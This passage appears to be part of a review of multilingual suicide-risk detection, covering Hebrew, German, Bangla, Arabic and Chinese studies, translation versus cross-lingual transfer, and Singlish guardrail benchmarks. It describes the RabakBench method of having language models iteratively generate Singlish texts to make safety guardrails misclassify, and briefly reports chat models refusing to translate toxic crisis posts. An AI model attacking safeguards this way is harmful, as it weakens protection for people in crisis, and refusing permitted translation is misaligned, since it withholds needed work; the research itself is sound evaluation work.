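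This agreement is very high for such a difficult judgement. One possible reason is that the three experts worked with a list of 111 suicidal words and phrases. They had instructions to consider the context too, but people who look for the same words will tend to agree, so their agreement does not show that they caught despair expressed in other words. The researchers did not record how many of the suicidal posts contained none of the listed phrases, which would be the most useful number here.

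### When positive cases are rare

If 1% of conversations show imminent risk, a model that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, so ordinary training may push a model towards flagging nothing. Developers can give each rare example more weight, as Woldegiorgis and colleagues did. They can also repeat the rare examples (oversampling), discard some of the common ones (undersampling) or write variations of the rare ones.

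All of these are reasonable ways to treat training data. The test data should keep its natural proportions, or the score won't reflect how well the classifier would work in actual use. Thomas and colleagues oversampled both the training and test data, which expanded their test set from 337 sessions to 420 and made the three risk categories equally common.

### SR-BERT: Hebrew crisis chats

SR-BERT is a model for Sahar, an Israeli service that offers anonymous crisis support by chat. After each conversation, Sahar's counsellors note whether the person showed suicide risk, which gave the developers about 17,000 labelled conversations. Around 18% showed general risk, meaning suicidal thoughts without immediate danger, and 0.98% showed imminent risk, meaning likely suicidal behaviour within hours or days. Psychologists relabelled 500 conversations, and their agreement with the counsellors was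 0.77 on a scale similar to kappa.

BERT models first learn a language from a large body of text (pre-training), then learn a particular task from labelled examples. SR-BERT builds on a Hebrew BERT model that can process only 512 words or word fragments at a time, too few for many crisis chats. SR-BERT therefore processes each message separately, adds the sender's role (counsellor or help-seeker), and passes the results to a second network that processes the whole conversation.

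The developers also had psychologists compile a lexicon of 3,094 phrases associated with suicide risk, based largely on clinical questionnaires. They built it into the pre-training rather than using it as a keyword list. The software hides most of the sentences in a chat, and the model has to predict from the rest how often five risk factors, such as loss of hope or a lack of belonging, come up in the whole conversation. Because this task needs no risk labels, the model can also learn from unlabelled chats.

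The lexicon exercise seems to have worked. Of the conversations that SR-BERT classified as safe, 5.2% actually showed risk, compared with 7.1% without the exercise and 8.3% for an earlier Hebrew model. The exercise helped most in conversations with no explicit suicide terms, where SR-BERT scored roughly 53 out of 100 on F2 (a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight), compared with about 35 without it.

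Imminent risk was much harder to detect, because the data contained only 172 examples. To separate imminent from general risk, the developers trained a second model only on the risky conversations, about 5% of which were imminent. It found 39% of the imminent cases. After they discarded most of the general-risk examples, repeated the imminent ones and swapped in similar phrases from the lexicon, it found 61%, with a precision of 40%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of just 23 imminent cases, of which the model found 9 at first and 14 later. An improvement of five conversations is encouraging, but much of it could be luck. The model still labelled the cases it missed as general risk, so a counsellor would have had some warning.

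### German youth chats

Thomas and colleagues had far less data, only 1,011 training sessions. This was enough because they started from XLM-RoBERTa, a model pre-trained on text in 100 languages, including German. The trained model sorted sessions into three categories: not suicidal, suicidal ideation, and a more advanced stage that includes planning and attempts. Its F1 scores were 0.98, 0.68 and 0.71, respectively. An older type of model, built on German word vectors, scored 0.71, 0.61 and 0.39 on the same sessions.

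The model rarely classified a suicidal session as harmless, and it mostly had trouble telling the two levels of risk apart. But the harmless sessions may have been unusually easy to classify, because the team left out sessions too short to assess and replaced any control session that mentioned severe self-harm. A live service would have to handle both kinds of session.

The model's probabilities were also unreliable. Among sessions it gave more than a 50% chance of suicidal ideation, the true share was higher than predicted. Anyone who took those probabilities literally when setting a threshold would choose the wrong one. The researchers recommend recalibrating the model before any clinical use.

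### Bangla posts and character n-grams

*Bangla Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Hussen, Polas and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 classifiers on 12,823 social media posts, half of them suicidal. Bangla has many word endings, like Turkish, and no fixed spelling in Latin letters, like Hindi. The simpler models therefore used character n-grams (runs of n neighbouring characters).

The Bangla word for "tired" is ক্লান্ত, which someone typing in Latin letters might write as "klanto" or "clanto". A word-based model treats these spellings as unrelated words. A model based on runs of three letters splits "klanto" into *kla, lan, ant, nto* and "clanto" into *cla, lan, ant, nto*. Three of the four runs match, so most of what it learns from one spelling carries over to the other. The same applies to typing errors and to different endings on one root. However, neither Latin spelling shares a character with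 ক্লান্ত, so the model still needs examples in both scripts. The paper's claim of complete immunity to mixed Bangla and English is therefore too strong.

The best of these simple models, a ridge classifier, adds up a weight for each n-gram, much as Facebook's early system did with chunks of text. It reached an F1 of 0.915 and took 0.32 seconds per post on an ordinary processor. A BiLSTM, a neural network that reads the words both forwards and backwards, reached 0.921 but took 5.23 seconds. One machine could therefore process about 270,000 posts a day with the ridge classifier and 16,500 with the BiLSTM. Hussen and colleagues reasonably prefer the ridge classifier, since a backlog of unread posts could easily do more harm than an F1 lower by 0.006.

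The timings need checking before anyone relies on them. Five seconds is very long for such a small network, and the paper elsewhere gives the ridge classifier's time as 0.001 seconds. The labels are also hard to assess because the paper doesn't identify the annotators, though it calls the annotation "clinical grade".

### Why a high F1 does not show parity

The best English scores are higher than any of these. *Achieving Clinical Reliability in Suicide Risk Detection* (Berghia, 2025) reports an F1 of 97.4% for RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, on a balanced sample of 10,000 Reddit posts. The table lists this score with those of the other systems, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

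| Data | Source of the labels | Share of positive cases in the test | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Reddit (Berghia) | probably the forum of origin | 50% | 0.97 |
| Bangla, social media (Hussen and colleagues) | annotators not identified | 50% | 0.92 |
| Amharic, Facebook and Telegram (Woldegiorgis and colleagues) | three experts with a keyword list | about 50%, judging from the scores | 0.83 |
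| German, youth crisis chats (Thomas and colleagues) | three trained raters | a third for each level of risk | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Hebrew, imminent risk (SR-BERT) | counsellors | about 1% | 0.48 |

The English score is about twice the Hebrew one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the tests contained different shares of risky posts. Suppose the English model misclassifies 2.6% of both risky and harmless posts, which would produce its score on balanced data. If only 1% of posts were risky, as in the Hebrew test, 100,000 posts would produce 974 correct flags and 2,574 false alarms. Precision would fall to 27% and F1 to 0.43, slightly below the Hebrew score. That doesn't make the Hebrew system better, because judging whether danger is imminent is a different task from recognising suicidal posts.

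The Amharic row shows how hard it can be to tell what share of the test cases were positive. Suicidal posts make up 37% of that data set, but the published accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about half of the test posts were suicidal. The paper does not explain the difference.

The English labels are a further problem. Berghia's sample probably comes from the large, evenly split Reddit set described earlier, which at least three of the studies reviewed by Gil Arias and colleagues used. According to *Detecting Suicidal Ideation in Text with Interpretable Deep Learning* (2025), the posts came from separate Reddit forums, one of them SuicideWatch, and the labels were ready-made. If the labels follow the forum, a post asking SuicideWatch how to help a friend is labelled suicidal, while a suicidal person's post elsewhere is not. A model can then score well by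 recognising the forum. The harmless posts may also be too easy to tell apart from the suicidal ones. In *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, some came from a forum about geopolitics.

Collecting posts by keyword inflates scores in a similar way. If every suicidal post in the data contains a phrase from a list, a classifier can score well by learning the list, and the test will not include posts that express despair only in idioms the list omits.

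Scores vary just as much within English. One system in the review by Gil Arias and colleagues scored 97% on Reddit posts and 75% on a collection of suicide notes, though the tasks may have differed. Another study in the review, on signs of depression, reported scores of 82% in Arabic and 60% in English, but this is weak evidence that Arabic speakers get better detectors.

### From a data set to a working detector

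There are no published results from live use for any of these systems. SR-BERT's developers describe it as a possible aid for counsellors once it has the necessary approvals. They are also working on an Arabic version, and clinicians fluent in Arabic are adapting the lexicon for it. The best evidence from a detector in live use still comes from English, where Swaminathan and colleagues reported shorter waiting times. No one appears to have published a study of what happened after a detector was put into use in another language.

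Sahar and krisenchat could run such a study fairly cheaply because their counsellors already record whether a person showed suicide risk. Either service could run a model silently for a few months and compare its flags with the counsellors' notes. This would test the model on data where risk is as common as it is in practice.

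## Translating the text or transferring a model from English

A developer with no labelled data in a language can use English resources in three ways. The first is to translate each incoming message into English and run an English classifier on it. The second is to translate an English data set into the target language and train a classifier on the translations. The third is to train a multilingual model on English data and apply it directly to the target language, the purest form of cross-lingual transfer (training a model in one language and using it in another). No method is best in every case, and most tests on suicide data are small or flawed.

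### What happens to a message

If a system translates "ya no puedo más" literally, as "I can't anymore", the English classifier may not recognise it, because English speakers rarely write that. A better translator might produce "I can't take it anymore", which the classifier would probably recognise. Fixed idioms are harder to translate. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (Schoene, Ortega and colleagues, 2024) mentions a Danish expression for dying that literally means "to put down the wooden clogs". A literal translation would lose the reference to dying.

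This option also requires the service to translate every message, including the harmless ones, and perhaps to send private messages to another company. Its main advantage is that one English classifier can serve many languages. Translating the training data instead is more work, as *T3L* (2023) points out, because the developer has to translate the data and retrain the classifier for each new language.

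Translated training data has the same weakness as a translated keyword list, because it contains English ways of expressing despair in the words of another language. In an example from Schoene and colleagues, a translation system turned "my suicide letter" into "Mein Selbstmordbrief", which is grammatical, but Germans would normally say "Mein Abschiedsbrief" ("my farewell letter"). Expressions with no English counterpart never enter the training data. Labels can also become wrong if the translator softens a post so much that it no longer sounds suicidal.

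A multilingual model avoids translation. XLM-RoBERTa, the model that Thomas and colleagues trained on German chats, uses one vocabulary of word fragments and one set of parameters for all its languages. It converts each text into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Its original training data doesn't label "tired" and "cansado" as equivalent, but people use them in similar contexts, so their representations tend to be similar. A classifier trained on English representations can then work on Spanish ones.

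As a simplified example, suppose a model represents each text with only two numbers. A classifier for finding tired people has learned from English texts to subtract the second number from the first and flag any result above 0.5. "I'm exhausted" has the representation (0.8, 0.1) and scores 0.7. The Spanish "Estoy agotada" has (0.8, 0.2) and scores 0.6, so the classifier flags it too. But the model was trained on much less Telugu, and it gives the same sentence in Telugu the representation (0.5, 0.4). The score is then 0.1, and the classifier misses it. This kind of error is hard to diagnose because it isn't visible in the numbers, whereas anyone who reads English can see when a mistranslated sentence makes no sense.

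### Evidence from other tasks

Researchers have compared the three options far more often on other tasks than on suicide risk. In *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification* (2023), translating the input into English worked better than both alternatives on most classification tasks, though multilingual models did better on simpler ones, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Either method could work better for detecting suicide risk, since explicit statements are easy to classify but hints may take some reasoning.

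The best method differed in other comparisons. *To Translate or Not to Translate* (2023) reports average scores across 18 African languages of 49 out of 100 for direct transfer and 64 for the best version of translated training data. The score for Xhosa rose from 23 to 70, but direct transfer worked better for Swahili. In *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2025), direct transfer with a large multilingual model beat both kinds of translation. In one of the *T3L* tests, translating the training data worked better for German and translating the input worked better for Greek.

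Translation into English is often better than translation out of it, which is an argument for translating messages into English instead of translating English training data into other languages. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested four translation models on COVID-19 texts in 30 languages. On a 100-point score that measures overlap with a human translation, NLLB, Meta's model for low-resource languages, averaged 41 when translating into English and 32 when translating from it. Scores for different target languages are only roughly comparable, but two of the other three models showed the same pattern.

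Toxic language is closer to suicide risk because it too involves slang, taboo and disguised spellings. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by researchers at Meta, compared toxic-language detectors in 17 languages. Translating posts into English beat using classifiers trained on a different kind of text in 13 of 16 languages, but beat using classifiers trained on the same kind of text in only 3 of 7. The comparison favoured translation somewhat, because the researchers used the best combination of translator and English classifier for each language. Still, it suggests that translation is a good substitute when the only available classifier was trained on a different kind of text. Translation helped less in languages with less text online, which often lack a good classifier too.

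The Meta team also found that chat models sometimes refused to translate toxic posts. Further training on translation largely solved this but could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages. A crisis service that translates with a chat model should send every refused message to a person, since these may well be the most serious.

### Arabic helpline calls, in Arabic and in English

The most direct test of translation for detecting suicide risk used calls to Lebanon's national helpline. Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, transcribed recorded calls on the helpline's own computers, removed identifying details, and translated the transcripts into English with a large language model. Operators had rated the callers on the Columbia scale during the calls. The team trained models on the Arabic and English transcripts and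 tested whether they could pick out high-risk calls, in which the caller's suicidal thoughts involved a method, an intent or a plan.

The table compares the team's main Arabic and English models on the same 60 test calls, 18 of them high-risk. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for high-risk calls and for other calls. ROC-AUC is the chance, as a percentage, that the model scores a randomly chosen high-risk call above a randomly chosen other call, so guessing would give 50. The false-alarm counts are derived from the published recall and macro-F1.

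| | Arabic transcripts | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk calls found, out of 18 | 12 | 16 |
| False alarms, out of 42 other calls | 3 | 6 |
| Macro-F1 | 81 | 85 |
| ROC-AUC | 91 | 93 |

The English model found four more high-risk calls but raised twice as many false alarms. The two models ranked the calls about equally well, so the English one may have just flagged calls more readily. One model was also built mainly for Arabic and the other for general use, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of language. Still, translation did no obvious harm, which is encouraging for calls in a spoken dialect that differs a good deal from written Arabic.

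Translation may have helped most before any training, which is the position a service with no labelled calls would be in. At that stage, the Arabic model found none of the 18 high-risk calls, while the English model already had a macro-F1 of 74.

These calls were probably easier to handle in translation than text messages would be. The median transcript had 732 Arabic words, so if the translator garbled one sentence, the model still had many others to use. Operators also ask the Columbia questions during the call, and many callers probably answered them explicitly. Finally, the team excluded 29 of 438 transcripts, about one in fifteen, because their translations were incomplete or malformed, but a helpline could not ignore those calls.

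### Eight data sets and a round trip through English

Raihan and colleagues tested large language models on more languages, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. They tested seven models on eight data sets, four about suicidal ideation and four about depression, in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai. They prompted each model in three ways: with no examples, with five examples, and with instructions to reason step by step and pay attention to emotions (chain-of-thought prompting).

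The table gives F1 scores for the four suicidal-ideation sets. The older models are classifiers that earlier researchers had trained on the data itself.

| Data set | Older model | Best of the seven models | Ministral, no examples | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | The same after a round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
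| Arabic | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The best large models roughly matched the older classifiers without any training on the data, though each "best" score is the highest of 21 combinations of model and prompt. Ministral, the smallest model at 8 billion parameters, did very badly, and training it on the data raised its scores only to between 0.48 and 0.64. A helpline that wants to keep messages on its own computers may only be able to run a small model, so it would learn very little from a vendor's results with a large one.

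Raihan and colleagues then translated every text into English and back into its original language, and ran the tests again. The last column of the table shows one result. This measures the damage from two translations, but a system that translates messages before classifying them would translate them only once and classify the English text. The second translation adds errors, so the round trip could make translation look worse than it is. It also misses any improvement that would come from a model being better at English than at Thai.

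In the researchers' tables, each model's loss hardly depended on the language, which doesn't support their conclusion that Spanish and Arabic suffered more than Portuguese. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o lost 0.07 on all eight data sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.06 on all eight. Gemini 2 Flash lost 0.09 and R1 lost 0.15 on every set except the Bengali one.

That is very strange, because translation quality varied widely. On a measure of how well a text keeps its meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, the Portuguese texts scored 0.86 after the round trip and the Spanish ones only 0.36. The sets also range in size from about a thousand texts to more than 33,000, so chance alone should have produced some variation. The paper does not explain the pattern. Until someone checks the underlying outputs, the round-trip scores are poor evidence about translation in any language.

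No one appears to have repeated these tests with the models of late 2026. Newer models still differ in whether they benefit from translation, at least on other tasks. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), a study of Luxembourgish news comments about language, GPT-5 did best on English translations and DeepSeek on the original comments.

### A six-language model built from Spanish tweets

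In *The First Multilingual Model For The Detection of Suicide Texts*, Zevallos, Schoene and Ortega (2025) translated training data from Spanish rather than English. They machine-translated 2,068 Spanish tweets, 498 of them suicidal, into English, German, Italian, Catalan and Portuguese, and trained three multilingual models on the resulting data. The best, mT5, reached an F1 of 88 out of 100 in both English and Spanish and 86 in German and Catalan. The paper's summary gives mT5's F1 as above 85, but its scores in Portuguese (84.8) and Italian (83.2) were slightly below that.

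These scores probably overstate how well the model would work on messages that Germans or Italians actually write. The paper names the LSL word list as its test set, which Schoene and colleagues made by machine-translating 50 English words and phrases. The German list has "Selbstmordbrief" for "suicide note", where Germans would normally write "Abschiedsbrief". A German model can therefore score well by recognising phrases that Germans hardly use, and missing "Abschiedsbrief" does not lower its score. All the entries are supposed to indicate suicidal thoughts, and the paper does not explain where the harmless test examples came from.

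Testing on translations overstates a model's performance even when the translations are good. Translators, human or machine, tend to choose standard words and regular sentences, and a model trained on translated text adapts to that style. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) demonstrates the effect on test sets that people had translated from English. Models trained on machine-translated text scored about two points higher on them than models trained on the original English, even when the training and test languages were different. This advantage is small, but it doesn't account for the effect of missing idioms, which a translated test may leave out altogether. For example, a German test made from Spanish tweets is unlikely to contain many uses of "lebensmüde".

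Zevallos and colleagues checked their translations with perplexity, which measures how easily a language model can predict a text. A fluent mistranslation can therefore score well. They acknowledge that people still need to check whether the translations preserve the meaning.

Anyone who repeats the exercise should keep all six versions of a tweet together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the model may classify a German test tweet correctly only because it was trained on the Spanish original with its label.

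### Risk summaries from Chinese speech

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) tried a less direct kind of translation in *Language-Agnostic Suicidal Risk Detection Using Large Language Models*. They used recordings of 600 Chinese teenagers, half of them at risk of suicide according to a clinical interview. The teenagers answered a question about coping with distress, described a picture of a face and read a fable aloud. Speech recognition software transcribed the recordings, and a large language model summarised anything that might relate to suicidal thoughts, once in Chinese and once in English. The researchers then trained Chinese classifiers on the Chinese summaries and English classifiers on the English ones.

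On the development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a system, the best Chinese classifier correctly classified 73% of the answers about distress and the best English one 66%. For the descriptions of the face, the English classifier did better, with 64% correct against 59%. Kim and colleagues concluded that signs of risk could carry over from Chinese to English without loss.

The results on the separate test set do not support that conclusion. The final systems, which also analysed the sound of the voice, scored 68% in Chinese and 61% in English on the development set but 54% and 47% on the test set, a drop that shows why developers should keep some data aside until the end. A simpler baseline scored 61%, and tossing a coin would get about 50%. The test covered only about 100 teenagers, so the difference between the two languages is just seven people. Because both systems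 did little better or worse than guessing, the study shows little about whether the English summaries lost anything.

### When the language changes the judgement

A model may also judge the same content differently depending on the language, even if the translation is accurate. To test this, Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and Qwen3 rate the severity of depression in English social media posts and their Chinese translations on four levels, from minimal to severe.

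Accuracy was low in both languages and differed little (45% in English and 43% in Chinese for GPT-4o), but both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated severity in 43 posts only in Chinese and in 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. The difference was clearest for moderate and severe depression. A service that compared only accuracy would miss that its Chinese speakers were more likely to be rated less ill than they were.

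The models showed a similar shift in a second task, deciding whether a conversation contained stigmatising remarks about mental illness. Qwen3's recall fell from 0.55 in English to 0.44 in Chinese, while its precision stayed at 0.93. GPT-4o's recall fell less, from 0.47 to 0.43. Both models also gave more stigmatising answers to most of the questionnaires when Xu and Hu asked in Chinese. For example, GPT-4o was more inclined to agree that seeing a therapist would make it feel inadequate.

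Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have learned attitudes to mental illness from Chinese text. However, the Chinese posts were machine translations, which may have toned down some of the distress. A second translation method gave broadly similar results, so one bad translator is not the whole explanation. The instructions changed language along with the posts, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A service could do this by keeping its instructions in English and changing only the language of the message.

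Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos (2024) found a shift in the same direction in an older test, reported in *Leveraging LLMs for Translating and Classifying Mental Health Data*. They had GPT-3.5 rate English posts about depression and Greek translations of them. It recognised 71% of the severe cases in English and 28% in Greek. But GPT-3.5 was so poor at this task in English that the result is weak evidence about current models.

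Ticona and Anastasopoulos, who studied urgency in general emergencies such as floods and storms, found the largest differences between languages. They wrote 100 scenarios with the help of a chatbot, machine-translated them into 29 languages and had a version of Llama 3.2 rate each one. It rated a major gas leak as critical in English and Indonesian, high in Spanish, medium in Chinese, low in Marathi and not urgent in Amharic. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a usable answer for more than a fifth of the scenarios.

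Ticona and Anastasopoulos also asked two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi to rate scenarios in English and in their own language, and they report that people's ratings were largely consistent across languages. It is hard to tell how consistent, because a figure the text gives for people appears in the model's half of the chart, and a figure it gives for the model appears in the human half. In one of the paper's examples, people moved two-thirds of the "very low" scenarios to "low" when they read them in translation.

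Only part of this carries over to suicide risk. The Llama model had 1 billion parameters, far fewer than Ministral, and the translation model was also small. Larger models would probably be much more consistent. People may also find it easier to agree about a gas leak than about an ambiguous message from someone in despair. But the study shows that a model can rate an emergency correctly in English and dismiss it in another language. If a helpline used such a model to decide whom to answer first, some people would wait longer because of the language they write in.

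### Which languages help each other

English may not be the best language to transfer from. In *When Does Hate Transfer*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) trained a hate-speech classifier in each of 14 languages and tested each classifier on all 14. No one appears to have done this for suicide risk, so their results are the best available guide, though indirect.

Classifiers usually worked best when trained on the language they were tested in. The English classifier reached an F1 of 78 out of 100 in French, 74 in Spanish and 69 in German, while classifiers trained on those languages scored 94, 90 and 90. Some other pairs did much better. The Urdu classifier scored 85 in Hindi, matching the Hindi classifier. Urdu and Hindi use different scripts but have nearly the same everyday grammar and vocabulary, so a team that needs a Hindi detector might do better to start with Urdu data than with English.

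Of the factors the researchers measured, similarity between languages best predicted successful transfer, but it left a lot unexplained. An Indonesian classifier scored 79 in Persian, almost as high as the Persian classifier, although the two languages are unrelated. The researchers suspect that shared topics and ways of speaking, which they did not measure, played a part.

Training one classifier on all 14 languages together raised scores by 2 to 5 points in English, Spanish, French and German but lowered them by 12 to 16 points in Hindi, Bengali, Persian and Malay. Using equal amounts of data from each language reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Training on small groups of languages that had transferred well to one another improved most scores by a few points. The researchers chose these groups after seeing the transfer results, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

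Classifiers trained in one language often caught slurs and open threats in another, even between distant languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but they often missed sarcasm, idioms and historical allusions. The Urdu classifier, for instance, missed sarcastic posts in Bengali that the Bengali classifier caught. If the same is true of suicide risk, a detector transferred from English will find people who state plainly that they want to die and miss many who only hint at it.

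A service could use both options by running a multilingual classifier on the original message and an English classifier on the translation, then flagging the message if either score is high. In a hypothetical case where each classifier found 70% of risky messages and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 91%. The real gain would be smaller because both would miss some of the same idioms. The service would also have to deal with false alarms from both. Even a few hundred labelled messages in the new language would help the service set a separate threshold for that language.

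## Dialects, creoles and code-switching

Before a service collects a few hundred labelled messages in a new language, it has to work out which language, dialect or mixture its users write in. A detector for English or Malay can do well in tests and still work poorly for many people in Singapore, who often mix the two with some Chinese. The best evidence comes from Singapore, where the government's technology agency has built a test and a detector for local usage. There is much less research elsewhere, and most of it is about depression, not suicide risk.

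### Where a standard-language detector goes wrong

Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, takes words from Malay, Tamil and Chinese varieties such as Hokkien. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of a forum comment about people eating and drinking late at night. The word "chionging" in the comment adds the English "-ing" to a Chinese word for rushing. The comment also mentions "lao uncles", or old men, who have been drinking "for a few hours liao", where "liao" means "already".

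Suppose a Singaporean writes "Work damn sian, tak boleh tahan". "Sian" expresses boredom or weariness, and "tak boleh tahan" is Malay for "can't stand it". Software that assigns each message to one language might label this one English because of the first two words or Malay because of the last three. A risk detector for English would find two ordinary words and four unknown ones. One for Malay would match "can't stand it" but miss that the writer is talking about work.

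Small grammatical words can also show whether something has already happened. In Singlish, "I tell my boss" could be about the past or the future, but "I tell my boss liao" means that the boss already knows. In a message about self-harm, the most urgent fact may be whether the person is thinking about it or has already done it, and a model that has never learned "liao" could get this wrong.

Romanised spelling can also make words from different languages look identical. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021), a paper on mixed Hindi and English, gives the example "kal me movie dekhne ja raha hu. How are the reviews?" The first sentence means "I am going to see a film tomorrow." Its "me" is the Hindi for "I", but it is spelled like the English pronoun. The character n-grams that helped the Bangla system with variant spellings would not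 help here, because the two words have the same spelling.

Ambiguous set phrases are also a problem. "Tak boleh tahan", like the Spanish "ya no puedo más", can express despair or just annoyance at a long queue. Local readers can usually tell which is meant from the rest of the message.

### How RabakBench was made

RabakBench tests guardrails, which are ready-made classifiers that screen the inputs or outputs of an AI system, usually for several kinds of harm. To build it, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025, *Lost in Localization*) collected and generated texts in Singlish, labelled them, and translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

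In the first stage, the team took comments from Singaporean web forums and rewrote some of them as requests to a chatbot. They also used language models to attack five guardrails. One model wrote a Singlish text, and another used the guardrail's classification of it to suggest how to cause a mistake next time. The team kept texts that a guardrail got wrong, both missed harms and false alarms, and a human reviewer removed any that made no sense or did not sound local. At least a fifth of the final 1,341 texts came from these attacks.

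In the second stage, the team compared six language models with six people fluent in Singlish on 50 texts. They kept the three models that agreed most closely with the people and labelled every text by majority vote. The average kappa between these models and the human consensus was 0.70, which is substantial agreement, but 50 texts covering six categories of harm can include only a few about self-harm.

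The self-harm category has two levels. The first covers ideation and encouraging other people to harm themselves, and the second covers action that is under way or imminent. Because the first level is broader than suicidal ideation, a guardrail can score well on it partly by catching abusive comments.

For the third stage, language professionals in Singapore agreed on 20 example translations per language. GPT-4o mini then translated all 1,341 texts, with some of those examples in its prompt to help it preserve slang and harmful tone. A language model wrote only two of the 20 final Malay examples. The professionals had often replaced standard Malay spellings with colloquial ones that sound similar, so informal Malay may also be a problem for detectors. Each translation kept the label of its Singlish original, bringing the total to 5,364 labelled texts.

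### Self-harm scores in four languages

Chua and colleagues tested 13 guardrails, five commercial and eight open-source. They mainly measured whether a guardrail flagged a harmful text for any reason. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard got the highest score in any language, an F1 of 86.6 out of 100 in Chinese. But 76.6% of the texts are harmful, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score 86.7.

Very low overall scores are more informative. WildGuard, an open-source guardrail, scored 79 in Singlish and 2 in Tamil. Amazon's guardrail scored 67 in Singlish and less than 1 in Chinese and Tamil, which it apparently does not support. A developer who tested only in English or Singlish might never notice the problem, because a guardrail that fails this way simply lets messages through.

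The table shows F1 scores for self-harm. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 and 4 have one score each because they have a single category for suicide and self-harm, which the team matched to both levels.

| Guardrail and level | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, ideation | 71.5 | 65.6 | 64.8 | 42.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, action | 28.4 | 20.5 | 16.3 | 18.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation, ideation | 64.8 | 46.8 | 45.8 | no score |
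| OpenAI Moderation, action | 14.1 | 5.0 | 15.7 | no score |
| Qwen3Guard, ideation | 55.0 | 54.5 | 59.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, action | 27.7 | 41.9 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| LlamaGuard 3, both levels | 68.6 | 66.6 | 64.1 | 34.7 |
| LlamaGuard 4, both levels | 54.9 | 62.7 | 44.2 | 19.4 |

All of these systems did worst on ideation in Tamil, which an overall score can hide. LlamaGuard 4 scored highest overall in Tamil (73.8, against 60.5 in Singlish), but its self-harm score was lowest in Tamil. Qwen3Guard's overall score was also higher in Tamil than in Singlish. These guardrails may have flagged Tamil texts about self-harm as something else, such as violence, or missed them while catching more of other harms. Either way, a service that shows a helpline only after a self-harm flag would often fail to show it for these texts.

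The paper gives only an unexplained dash for OpenAI Moderation in Tamil. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, uses a dash for unsupported or "zero-positive" categories. OpenAI Moderation has self-harm categories, and the Tamil set contains the same self-harm items as the others. The dash therefore probably means that the system flagged no Tamil text as self-harm, which for a Tamil speaker is as bad as a score of zero.

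Action covers the most urgent messages, but the low scores do not necessarily mean that the guardrails missed them, because a guardrail that labels an imminent attempt as ideation also loses points. The problem is partly how the team matched categories, since one of the two OpenAI categories they matched to action is for self-harm instructions, which are very different from a message by someone in immediate danger. In *LIONGUARD 2*, the same OpenAI system scores 51.1 for action instead of 14.1, apparently on the same Singlish texts. The action scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between products.

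### How much of the gap is real

The first-stage attacks targeted four of the 13 guardrails (OpenAI Moderation, LlamaGuard 3 and those of Amazon and Microsoft), as well as the original LionGuard, a Singaporean detector. The test therefore includes texts chosen because these systems got them wrong, so the four guardrails' scores probably understate how well they would do on ordinary Singlish. Because the attacks were in Singlish, they may have lowered the Singlish scores most and made the drop in other languages look smaller than it is. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard had an advantage because it follows a written policy and the team gave it RabakBench's own definitions.

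For guardrails that return a probability, the team counted any score above 0.5 as a flag. A separate threshold for each language might close some of the gaps.

Translation is a bigger problem in Tamil than in Chinese or Malay. People rated 200 machine translations in each language from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.83 for Chinese, 4.09 for Malay and 2.49 for Tamil. The Tamil examples that the professionals had chosen averaged 3.30. There were only two Tamil raters, who may have been strict, and many of the Hokkien and Malay words in Singlish have no direct Tamil equivalent. Texts kept their labels even if the translation had lost the hint of ideation, so the drop in detection performance in Tamil reflects both bad translation and bad detection. OpenAI Moderation's drop of 18 or 19 points in Chinese and Malay is better evidence of a language gap, because raters thought those translations were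 good.

A smaller test in *LIONGUARD 2* avoids translation. Native speakers wrote 391 cases in Chinese, Malay and Tamil, including harmless ones meant to look suspicious. OpenAI Moderation's F1 was 59 in Chinese, 45 in Malay and 22 in Tamil, so its weakness in Tamil is probably real. Google's guardrail scored 65, 70 and 63, and LlamaGuard 4 scored 48, 60 and 59, so neither was especially weak in Tamil. However, the cases differed between languages and the scores combine all harms, so LlamaGuard 4 could still be as weak on Tamil self-harm as RabakBench suggests.

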